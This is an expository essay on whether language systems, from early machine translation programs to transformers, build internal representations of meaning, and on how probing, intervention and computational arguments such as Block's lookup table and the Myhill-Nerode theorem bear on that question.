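# Intermediate semantic representations in language systems, and what they show about understanding

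## What lies between the text that goes in and the text that comes out

An intermediate semantic representation is an internal state of a language system that stands for what a text says and that the system uses to produce its output. A language system here is a program that takes in text and produces meaningful text, such as a translation program, a chatbot, or a program that summarises or answers questions. Engineers first faced the question of whether such a system needs this kind of internal state in the 1950s, when they tried to make computers translate. The question returned with large language models, which are neural networks that acquire their abilities from very large bodies of text. Nobody writes the inner workings of these networks by hand, so the answer can't be looked up in their design. The question also interests philosophers, because people who hold that a language model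 really understands and people who hold that it only shuffles words often base their case on what they suppose happens between input and output.

A black-box language function specifies which text a program returns for each text it is given, but not how the program gets from one to the other. Two programs that translate English into Italian can share the same function and work entirely differently inside. One might swap words by rules specific to English and Italian, while the other works out what the English sentence means and then composes an Italian sentence with that meaning. As long as both translate everything correctly, the Italian reader cannot tell them apart.

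### Three routes from one language to another

The classic list of what could happen between the input text and the output text comes from the history of machine translation. Hutchins (1995), in *Machine Translation*, distinguished three designs: direct translation, transfer and interlingua.

In direct translation, engineers build the whole program for one pair of languages in one direction, such as Russian into English. The program relies mainly on a large bilingual dictionary, and analyses the Russian only as far as it must to choose English words and put them in order. The program that Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated in January 1954 translated 49 carefully chosen Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Later direct translation programs had many more rules, but these were also local. SYSTRAN, whose English-French version went to the European Commission in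 1976, translated "agree" as *convenir* if the verb was passive and as *être d'accord* otherwise, according to Hutchins (1982), in *The Evolution of Machine Translation Systems*. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing what "agree" means.

The transfer design puts two representations between the input and output texts. The program turns the source sentence into an abstract representation that shows its grammar, converts this into a corresponding representation for the target language, and generates the target text from that. Because each representation is specific to one language, the English analysis can leave the verb "know" as it is. Only the conversion to French has to choose between *savoir* (to know a fact) and *connaître* (to be acquainted with someone).

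An interlingua is a single representation that serves every language. Analysis converts the source text into the interlingua, and generation produces the target text from it, so the same French generator works for any source language. Part of its appeal was that translating among many languages would take fewer programs. Direct translation among n languages takes n(n − 1) programs, one for each ordered pair, whereas an interlingua takes 2n, one for analysis and one for generation in each language. The counts are equal at three languages, but at twenty they are 380 and 40. The drawback is that the analysis must settle every distinction that any target language could require, such as the one between knowing a fact and knowing a person, even when the actual target language does not mark it.

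The idea dates from the start of the field. In *Translation*, a memorandum that set off much of the early research, Weaver (1949) compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers with a common foundation. They communicate badly by shouting from tower to tower, but well by going down to the shared basement. Weaver supposed that translation too might descend to a "real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and come up again in another tower. The memorandum also offers a different picture, in which a Russian article is really English in a strange code. Extended to many languages, that picture makes English a pivot language, the one natural language through which content from all the others passes, rather than a universal language that underlies them all.

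In the 1960s, two teams tried to build an interlingua that would represent meaning common to two languages, but neither got that far. The University of Texas team built METALS for German and English, and the Grenoble team built CETA for Russian and French. Both systems turned sentences into logical structures of predicates and their arguments, but then replaced the words through an ordinary bilingual dictionary, so, as Hutchins observed, the interlingua covered only syntax. METALS could not match "ignored her" with "took no notice of her" because the two phrases have different structures. The analysis also discarded information that the generator could have used, such as which noun had been the subject.

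By 1995 the distinction between transfer and interlingua systems was blurring. Hutchins noted that some transfer systems had interlingual features for certain areas of vocabulary, and some interlingua systems had transfer components. A trained network may well be mixed in the same way.

### The box in the pen

Any word-by-word method has trouble with words that have several senses. Weaver thought that context would resolve the ambiguity. Someone who reads a page through a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless, but if the hole is widened to show N words on either side, the sense becomes clear for a large enough N. The practical question was what the smallest sufficient N would be.

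In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that no amount of surrounding text would always let a machine choose the right sense of an ambiguous word. He had been the first full-time researcher in machine translation, working at MIT from 1951. His counterexample was a short children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and then John is very happy. Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two senses, a writing instrument and an enclosure where children play. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program could pick the right one, though any reader with enough English does so at once. Readers can do this because they know roughly how big these things are, and that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen. The translation dictionaries of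 the time did not record such facts, and a machine that lacked them would not be helped by reading more of the story, since stories seldom mention the size of a pen.

Choosing word senses by subject matter would not reliably solve this problem. If "inkstand" nearby makes the program select the writing pen, it gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. The neighbouring words are the same in both sentences, but the object that would have to fit inside the other is different.

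Colleagues asked Bar-Hillel why they should not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He called that a demand for a universal encyclopedia and thought it hardly worth discussing, but he gave a good reason for rejecting it. Somebody who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts rather than storing them all, and he knew of no serious proposal for getting a machine to make the same inferences when a person would. He granted that a whole scientific article might contain no sentence that required such knowledge. He concluded only that, in practice, a translation service that sometimes meets such a sentence needs a human editor.

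"No imaginable program" was too strong as a forecast about outputs. In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) asked three systems to translate the passage into Italian. Google Translate and DeepL returned *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen, while GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, returned *penna*, the writing instrument. This was an informal trial of one passage on systems that are now old, so it is not a basis for ranking them. Farrell, himself a translator, denied that *recinto* showed any awareness of size. A system could produce the word without such awareness, but the output alone does not rule it out.

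Word statistics alone can resolve an ambiguity. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, give the example "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." In their illustration, a statistical system trained on a large collection of English and French novels might give *canard* (the bird) a probability of 0.1 and *baisser* (to lower) 0.9 because "football" appears nearby. The system would need no knowledge of how balls fly or why people crouch. Word statistics may also explain the choice of *recinto*.

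Larger tests suggest the shortcut has limits. For *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) wrote 1,200 test items, each with a source sentence and two contrasting translations that common sense should decide between. Neural translation systems scored 60.1%, where guessing would score about 50%. One item, reproduced in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023), is a Chinese sentence about an enemy division, with a verb that would ordinarily be translated as "eat up" but here has to be translated as "destroy". Systems have improved a great deal since 2020. Still, Martelli, Perrella and colleagues report in *DiBiMT*, a more recent benchmark of ambiguous words, that translation systems struggle with these words, especially in their infrequent meanings. This would be expected if the systems relied partly on frequency where a human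 reader uses knowledge.

### A chessboard between two strings

In *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Cohn-Gordon gives a cleaner example of a program that needs to work out what the symbols stand for. The program receives the string "8/8/8/4p1K1/2k1P3/8/8/8 b - - 0 1" and must say whether Black can capture anything. The string is in a standard notation for chess positions, in which capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, digits count empty squares, slashes separate the rows, and the "b" means that Black is to move. The natural program rebuilds the board, with a black king on c4, a black pawn on e5, a white pawn on e4 and the white king on g5. The answer is no, because the black pawn captures diagonally and both of its diagonal squares are empty, while the black king is two columns from the white pawn and cannot reach it.

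The program takes in a string and puts out a word, but Cohn-Gordon thinks trying to write it without representing the board in between is doomed. Programmers would call such a program hacky. This is hard because captures depend on how squares lie in two dimensions, and the characters for two neighbouring squares can be far apart in the string, as those for the two pawns are here.

The board is about as pure an example of an intermediate semantic representation as one can get. It represents the situation that the string describes, the rest of the program works on it, and the programmer can point to it in the code. It also doesn't depend on the notation, since a list of the pieces in French would lead to the same board. The example shows how sensible people write such a program, but a program could give the right answers without containing a board, because a table that lists each position with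 its answer would return the same outputs.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about language models tend to slide between these claims:

- The system has an intermediate semantic representation.
- That representation is language-independent, which means that it is the same for texts that say the same thing in different languages.
- The system understands what it outputs.

A system can represent meaning in a way that is specific to one language. A good transfer program, for example, would capture what an English sentence says in categories made for English, and would then need a further step to reach the French ones. But a system cannot use the same representation of meaning for several languages without representing meaning in the first place.

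The chess program represents the board internally, but few people would say that it understands chess. The best-known argument that correct handling of symbols is not enough for understanding is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers Chinese questions from a rulebook without knowing Chinese. Cohn-Gordon, taking the viewpoint of another philosopher, Gilbert Ryle, holds that ChatGPT does understand, because it responds as one would expect of something that understands. He also insists that one will find no rules of reasoning and no database of facts inside it. For Ryle, looking for understanding behind intelligent behaviour resembles the mistake of a visitor who has seen all the departments in Oxford and then asks where the university is. If Ryle is right, one can attribute understanding without examining the machine's internals. However, although nobody put rules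 or a database into ChatGPT, training can produce structures that nobody put in, so whether it contains them has to be investigated.

The word "understanding" is ambiguous even when applied to people. *Understanding is translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a bilingual person can translate a Japanese sentence about an integral into English without knowing what an integral is. The post recommends asking whether someone can translate between X and some particular Y, rather than whether they understand X. This is a useful way to describe abilities, but it defines successful translation as a kind of understanding, so it cannot help anyone who wants to know whether translation is evidence of understanding.

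### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer changes the numbers. The vector at one layer for one position in the text is called a hidden state.

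Layers also move information between positions through a mechanism called attention. For each position, the network computes weights over the positions available to it and mixes in a weighted average of the information they hold. This is how "box" can affect the hidden state at "pen". In a model that generates text, only the position itself and earlier positions are available.

After the last layer comes the unembedding, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If h is the final hidden state at the end of the text so far, and W is a matrix with one row per token, the scores are s = Wh, and the probability of token t as the next one is

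p(t) = exp(s_t) / Σ_u exp(s_u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training rests on the same prediction: an automatic procedure feeds the network existing text and adjusts its numbers so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. Chat models go through further training after that, but they still produce their answers one token at a time.

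Nothing in this design determines how the model gets from one language to another. Training rewards the right next token, whatever leads to it. When the Italian translation of Bar-Hillel's sentence has reached "the box was", the next word already depends on which sense of "pen" is meant, because Italian has *nel recinto* ("in the playpen") but *nella penna* ("in the writing pen"). By then the hidden states might contain a representation of a child's enclosure that belongs to no language, something closer to the English word "playpen", or only associations that happen to raise the score of *nel*. The output for this one sentence would not distinguish between the three.

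### Outputs only, or hidden states too

How much an investigator can find out depends on their access to the model. Users of a commercial model usually see only its outputs, sometimes with probabilities attached. But they choose the inputs, so they can still test the model by changing the sizes of the objects in the story, or by asking the same question in another language, and comparing the answers. Investigators who work for the developer, or who study a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) have been published, can also record the hidden states and alter them in the middle of a run. Altering them helps show which information affects the output, because a hidden state can also carry information that later layers never use.

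It makes sense to start with definitions, because without an agreed idea of what would count as a language-independent representation of meaning, almost any regularity in the numbers could pass for one. The next question, how much correct behaviour proves by itself, is one of principle and needs no model. Experiments on inputs and outputs follow, since anyone can run them. After them comes the work on hidden states, first reading them, then comparing them across languages, then changing them to see how the text changes. The argument about understanding can wait until those results are in, although a follower of Ryle would take it up straight after looking at the outputs.

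## What would count as a representation of meaning independent of language

Machine learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, whatever it contains. In that sense every transformer has intermediate representations, and it remains open whether any of them represents meaning. Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for a state that helps explain what a system does, including its errors. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns this stricter sense into three testable requirements. For a hidden state to represent a property of a text, the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

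### Information, use and the possibility of error

Suppose a model is translating Bar-Hillel's story into Italian, and the property in question is the sense of "pen". To test for information, an investigator collects the hidden states for many sentences that contain the word and trains a probe, a small separate model, to predict the sense from the state. If the probe also succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the states carry information about the sense. The amount is the mutual information

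I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where Z is the sense, h is the hidden state, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the sense before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two senses are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and a state that always settles the matter carries that whole bit.

To test for use, the investigator removes this information from the state, changes as little else as possible, and looks at the output. If the model uses the information, the output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding gives the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" by assigning 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing it should bring the two close to 50% each. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of this, even if the answer got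 worse, because the singular verb would still get 99% and the investigator would have damaged something else.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation by imagining that BERT, a language model from 2018, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One explanation is that its hidden state marks "waltzes" as a verb. An investigator can test this by changing the state to mark the word as a noun. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the explanation gains support. If the state had no information about parts of speech, there would be no misrepresentation to correct.

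*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last requirement, the possibility of error, and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a narrow task. It also objects that Harding's account is less general because it defines representation relative to a task. Harding offers the requirements as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. But the possibility of error is useful when the property is meaning, because it helps to settle what a state is about. For example, a state might be active whenever "inkstand" occurs near "pen". In "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure, the state is right about the neighbouring word but wrong about the sense. Whether this counts as an error depends on how later layers use the state. If they produce the Italian for a writing pen, they are using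 the state as a sign of the word's sense, and it is mistaken.

### What belief adds

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a standard for a more demanding case. They ask when an internal state counts as a belief, by which they mean roughly a mark of "true" or "false" that the model attaches to a sentence and uses in working out what to output. They propose four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

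- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the marks are logically consistent, and they don't change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the marks works across subjects, for example for cities as well as numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the marks in producing its output.

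Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement corresponds to Harding's information requirement, and the two accounts largely agree about use, although use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a noun changes from singular to plural, we can predict how the verb should change. But accurate beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker, so knowing that a model has them doesn't tell us what it will output. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate misrepresentation requirement redundant, because a model that can mark sentences as true can mark a false one as true. Their other two requirements, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in Harding's account.

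Their earlier work shows why they added coherence. Other researchers had trained probes that appeared to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. On a set of common facts, these probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes had apparently picked up something that coincided with truth only in statements without negation.

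A representation of meaning need not be a belief. "Penguins can fly" is false, but a model that represents the sentence's meaning has made no mistake, so accuracy here has to mean agreement with the text, not the world. The coherence requirement is almost the same as it is for beliefs. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same arrangement, and a state that represents the arrangement should not depend on which sentence the model read.

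### Why information comes cheap

The information requirement is much easier to meet than it looks. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, for the kind of transformer that generates text, different texts almost surely produce different hidden states. Let r(s; θ) be the final hidden state at the last token of text s, where θ stands for all the network's weights. With probability one over the random choice of starting weights,

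s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all texts up to the model's maximum length, and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Mathematicians call such a mapping injective.

The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two different texts as a function of the weights. Transformers consist of very smooth functions, which mathematicians call real-analytic, so this distance is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has zero probability of landing in it. The proof rules out the first possibility by constructing a setting that separates the two texts. It then shows that training cannot move a spread-out range of possible weights into the thin set. Exceptions exist, but someone has to engineer them, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting vector. According to *Recovering Input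 Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, meets all the conditions of the theorem.

Computers round their numbers, so two states that differ in theory might still coincide in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested. They also reconstructed texts from their hidden states. Given the hidden states at one layer for every position, their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the observed state, then does the same for each later token. It recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error.

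So the hidden states contain the whole text, and in that sense whatever follows from it, including its meaning. But the theorem also covers an untrained network with random weights, and nobody would say that network represents meaning. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) had already reached a similar conclusion about BERT. If BERT's hidden states are all different, as the paper assumes, they hold exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence does, so the printed sentence would pass the information test just as well.

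The important measure is therefore how easily the information can be extracted, which Pimentel and colleagues said needed a proper definition. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct "The box was in the pen" from the hidden states, then work out the sense of "pen" from what the probe had learnt about toy boxes. Its success would reveal nothing about the model, which is why probing experiments need limits and controls. A probe's failure is also weak evidence, since the theorem guarantees that a better probe could find the information.

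### Why a test of use also needs limits

Altering the hidden states often gets around this problem, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that tests of use can become uninformative in the same way. In a common type of experiment, the investigator guesses which algorithm a network follows and maps the network's hidden states to the algorithm's steps. The investigator then transfers the value of one step from one run to another and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs give different states.

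Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this triviality in language models whose weights were still random. On a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, their maps reached 100% agreement with the proposed algorithm. Allowing only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of hidden states but not bend it, removes the triviality. However, there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so linear maps could miss real representations. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a map that is too weak and one that is too strong. In practice, an investigator can fix the type of map in advance and repeat the experiment on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy does equally well, the result is weak evidence about what the trained one has learnt.

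A system can also use a representation to different degrees. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes three findings about location: that a researcher can recover it from a model's states, that the model itself uses it to tell places apart, and that the model uses spatial relations to infer routes. A similar distinction applies to the sense of "pen". A translation system might use it only to choose an Italian noun, while another system might also use it to answer whether Little John could climb in after his box. The broader use would be much better evidence that the state stands for an enclosure.

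### How far the independence reaches

If different texts always produce different hidden states, then an English sentence and its Italian translation never produce the same one. A claim that a representation is language-independent must therefore be about part of the state, such as a group of directions in the space of hidden states. This part must carry the content and stay nearly the same while other parts vary with the language and wording. The later layers must also use it, since otherwise it would only be a regularity that the investigator happened to find.

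In the weakest sense, a representation is independent of language if it stays the same across paraphrases in one language. METALS, the 1960s system for German and English, did not achieve even this. A stronger requirement is that the representation stay the same across languages. Investigators testing for this have to be careful with names, numbers and related words, since "problem" and *problema* look alike whether or not a system has represented their meaning. The strongest requirement is that it stay the same across text and computer code or images. A chess position written in standard notation and a photograph of the board would then lead to the same state, although the match can only be partial because the photograph also shows what the pieces are made of.

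Sameness alone proves little at any of these grades, because a state that never changed would also be independent of language. The relevant part of the state must also differ when the meaning differs, even if the words stay the same. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the pair "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise". A state that recorded only the topic, two people and a call, could be identical across many languages and still leave out who called whom.

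### Must it look like a sentence?

The best-known theory of a representation of meaning independent of any natural language is that people think in an inner language, often called Mentalese. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended it in *The Language of Thought* (1975). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the best psychological theories of the time assumed such a language, which was a good reason to believe in it. Another argument starts from how thoughts combine. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. This is easy to explain if the thought has separate parts for Louise, Abdel and calling, and rules for putting them together.

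Mentalese would be independent of English and Italian, but it would still have the structure of a language. Other representations of meaning, such as pictures and maps, don't have that structure. One can delete "red" from "a red dog" and leave "a dog", but one can't take the red out of a picture of a red dog and leave the rest, because the same patch of the picture shows both the colour and the shape. The chessboard in Cohn-Gordon's example is more like a map. The positions of the pieces show that the white pawn is directly in front of the black one, and no separate symbol means "in front of". Some critics of Fodor hold that at least part of human thought works with maps or images, and others that networks of simple connected units are a better model of the mind. Fodor replied that such a network might just be the machinery on which Mentalese runs.

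The search in language models should therefore include formats that don't resemble sentences. The numbers in a hidden state can encode a sentence-like structure, a map, or something that resembles neither. If the structure is sentence-like, swapping the parts for Louise and Abdel should produce the output for the reversed sentence. If the swap fails, the state may still represent the event in another format.

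### Four hypotheses and what they predict

There are four main possibilities for what a multilingual model does between input and output. In the table, English stands for whichever language is the pivot.

| Hypothesis | Tests from outside | Hidden states | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input-output pairs | Good answers to familiar texts, poor ones to new texts; changing a decisive detail often leaves the answer as it was | Texts with the same meaning share little beyond their wording | Transferring part of a state brings in a stored answer or spoils the output |
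| Separate machinery for each language | Facts learnt in one language are missing in another | Paraphrases share a component, but translations do not | Content taken from a French run has no sensible effect in a Chinese one |
| A pivot language | Distinctions that English lacks get lost between two other languages | Middle layers resemble English words, whatever the input language | Content moves between languages, but in English categories |
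| A shared code that belongs to no language | Facts carry over between all languages, and distinctions that English lacks survive | Translations share a component that is no closer to English than to other languages | Content moves between languages with all its distinctions |

Separate machinery could satisfy all three of Harding's requirements within each language, so ruling it out takes evidence from more than one language. The pivot and the shared code are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that translations share a component and that content can move from one language to another. The best test cases are distinctions that two languages make and English does not. Italian and French both have a familiar and a polite way of addressing one person, where English has only "you". If a model translates the Italian for "Where are you going?" into French by way of English alone, it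 has to guess between *tu* and *vous*. A shared code could preserve the distinction. But a correct *tu* would not refute the pivot hypothesis outright, because attention also lets the model copy the form of address directly from the Italian words.

A real model may combine several of these. It could store common greetings whole, process a rare language with separate machinery, and use a shared code for the languages most common in its training text. That shared code might also be closer to English than to other languages because most of the training text was English, in which case the difference between a pivot and a shared code would be a matter of degree.

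## Whether correct outputs require such a representation

A large enough table of stored input-output pairs can reproduce any behaviour, so correct outputs never strictly require an internal representation of meaning. Real programs cannot use a complete table, because they have limited memory and must respond to texts that nobody anticipated. It is harder to settle whether these limits also force a program to represent what texts mean.

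### A table of all conversations

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and tries to identify the machine. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could do well at this game without thinking. Its designers could fill a "dictionary" with a response to every possible input, given everything typed earlier, and the machine would only have to look up the right entry.

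*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) works the idea out in detail. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every conversation in which one party responds sensibly, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say at each point. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A variant arranges the list as a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might type and one stored reply on each branch.

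This machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He allowed that Martians who acted like us might process information very differently and still be intelligent.

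The machine doesn't represent what the conversation is about either. Its place in the tree identifies everything typed so far, so it carries information about things such as the sense of "pen". But "The box was in the pen" and "The pen had the box in it" lead to separate branches that have nothing in common. An investigator who applied Harding's test of use would find nothing to remove, because no part of the machine's state separately carries the information about the sense. The machine works without the meaning that the programmers relied on when they wrote the replies.

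### How large the table would be

Block considered the objection that such a table could never exist. By one estimate, English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs far fewer entries because it branches only where the judge types something, but 50 remarks by the judge would still produce (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches.

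The numbers are smaller for a single short text, but still hopeless. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of strings of 20 tokens is

50,000^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93.

A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A lookup table could leave out most strings because they are gibberish, but storing a single yes or no for each of Block's 10^15 sensible sentences would still take about sixty times as much memory as the network has.

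Block replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. He was arguing against the view that intelligence just is the capacity to respond sensibly, and one imaginable counterexample refutes a claim about what a concept means. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing's paper, pointed out that Turing had offered a criterion for thinking, not a definition. On that reading, the table shows only that the test would fail in a world very unlike ours, where a computer could store an astronomically large table and search it in a reasonable time. Turing took practical limits seriously. In a 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a computer could analyse chess completely if one didn't mind waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that this "time factor" was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty.

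Language models run on real computers, which can't store a table of answers to more than a tiny share of the texts a model might receive. A model can still have stored answers to common texts, so a test made up of familiar questions won't show whether it retrieved its answers or computed them.

### Compression without meaning

A program that responds correctly to far more texts than it could store must compress the table into rules that each cover many texts. But those rules need not involve meaning. For example, one line of code can correctly reverse any of the 9.5 × 10^93 strings.

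Rules that ignore meaning can also produce some plausible conversation. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitates a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so if someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it asks what else comes to mind when they think of their father. It also swaps "you" and "I" to turn a remark into a question. The program rarely fooled people for long if they tried to find its limits. Still, Block thought that a program combining tricks like these with a fairly small number of stored conversations might do as well in Turing's game as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention.

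Block also imagined a computer that does not use the table. It starts from the positions and velocities of all the particles in your body and calculates how they move when light from a screen reaches your eyes, including how your fingers then type. Block thought this computer would not be intelligent, even though its program, unlike the table, would not grow with the length of the conversation. But it may still represent something. If states of your brain stand for what you read, the calculation contains counterparts of those states, and they affect which keys the simulated fingers press.

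So the size of the table proves that a capable model compresses. To show that it also represents meaning, one has to argue that no compact rule gives the right outputs without tracking what the text says. Choosing the sense of "pen" by looking for "inkstand" nearby is a compact rule, but it is sometimes wrong. Such rules are less likely to work for a story in which a situation changes step by step, and in simple cases one can calculate exactly how much information a program has to store.

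### Five objects and three boxes

The calculation uses a theorem that the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s. Imagine a program that reads a text once from left to right and keeps nothing but its current internal state. Let f(w) be the correct output after the text w, and write xz for the text x followed by the text z. Two texts x and y are equivalent if

f(xz) = f(yz) for every continuation z,

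including the empty one. Texts that are equivalent to each other form a class. The smallest correct program has exactly one state for each class. (The original theorem is about programs that accept or reject a string, but the same reasoning covers other outputs.)

Suppose that x and y are not equivalent, so that some continuation z requires different outputs after x and y. If both texts left the program in the same state, it would give the same output after z, and at least one would be wrong. Every class therefore needs its own state. One state per class is also enough, because equivalent texts remain equivalent whatever comes next.

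A set of stories might involve five objects (a key, a coin, a ring, a stamp and a button) and three boxes. Every object starts in box 1, and each sentence puts one object in one box. There are 5 × 3 = 15 possible sentences, so there are 15^10 possible stories of ten sentences. If each story can be in English or Italian, the total is 2 × 15^10, or about 1.2 × 10^12. But each object can end up in only three places, so there are only 3^5 = 243 possible final arrangements.

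Suppose the program has to answer questions about where an object is with a box number. One English story puts the key in box 2, then the coin in box 3, then the key back in box 1. An Italian story has one sentence, *La moneta va nella scatola 3* ("The coin goes in box 3"). The two stories are equivalent because both leave the coin in box 3 and everything else in box 1, and any further sentence changes both situations in the same way. Two stories that leave even one object in different boxes are not equivalent, because a question about that object has different answers. The equivalence classes are therefore exactly the situations, and the smallest program that can answer the questions needs 243 states at the end of a story, whatever the language. Recording one of these states takes about 8 bits, and recording a ten-sentence story takes about 40.

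In this small world, every correct program of minimal size has one state for each situation, whether the text is in English or Italian. Researchers can also use these classes to test a model from the outside, by checking whether it treats equivalent texts alike.

The number of states depends on the task. If the program has to continue the story in its original language, an English story and an Italian one are no longer equivalent, and the smallest program has 2 × 243 = 486 states. If it has to be able to repeat the story word for word, no two stories are equivalent, so it needs a separate state for each of the 1.2 × 10^12 stories. Predicting ordinary text falls in between. An author who has called the coin "the penny" will probably do so again, so a good predictor has to keep track of the wording as well as the situation.

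Having the minimum number of states, 486, also doesn't determine how a program organises them. One program could have five slots that record where each object is and a sixth that records the language. Reading would then take 30 rules, one for each of the 15 sentences in each language, and the five slots would be a language-independent representation of the situation. Another program could number its states at random and look up the next state in a table with 486 × 15 = 7,290 entries. State 17 might stand for the coin being in box 3 in English, and state 402 for the same situation in Italian, with nothing to connect them, so the program would in effect have separate machinery for each language.

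### Looking back instead of keeping track

Transformers don't fit the theorem's assumptions well, because attention gives them access to earlier hidden states as well as the current one. A transformer asked where the key is could look back for the last sentence that mentions the key and copy the box number, or answer "1" if there is no such sentence. This method always gives the right answer in the box world. It is compact and works equally well for new stories, but it never builds a representation of the whole situation.

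The theorem still holds here, because it only requires stories with different outcomes to leave the program in different states, and a stored copy of the text satisfies that. Nikolaou and colleagues' injectivity result implies that a transformer has a different hidden state for each story, which is about as far from minimal as it could be. Looking back through the text gets harder when the stories contain sentences such as "swap the contents of boxes 1 and 2", because the program then has to follow an object back through every swap. Updating a record of the situation sentence by sentence may then be easier, but that depends on what the network can compute in its limited number of layers and on what it happens to learn in training.

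Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules if their training objectives differ. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss networks that learn to turn statements into questions. In a 2018 experiment, networks learnt a rule based on word order. Such a rule might move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which works for "The dog will bark" but turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into "Can the dog that swim will bark?" In 2025, other researchers used the same data with a different training objective, and their models learnt the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure.

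Futrell and Mahowald reject the inference that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. They point out that people learn language from sounds, yet nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. Some linguists who commented on their work had the opposite worry, that a model's match with human behaviour doesn't by itself justify conclusions about the steps behind human behaviour. Both points seem right, so neither a model's training data nor its performance is enough to establish how it works inside.

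### What a shared code would save

An interlingua was attractive because it reduces the number of mappings needed for translation. With 100 languages, a shared hub needs 200 mappings, while direct translation needs 9,900, one for each directed pair. This is also an argument for a shared code in a multilingual model, because the model has a limited number of weights and can use more of them for other things if fewer repeat the same work.

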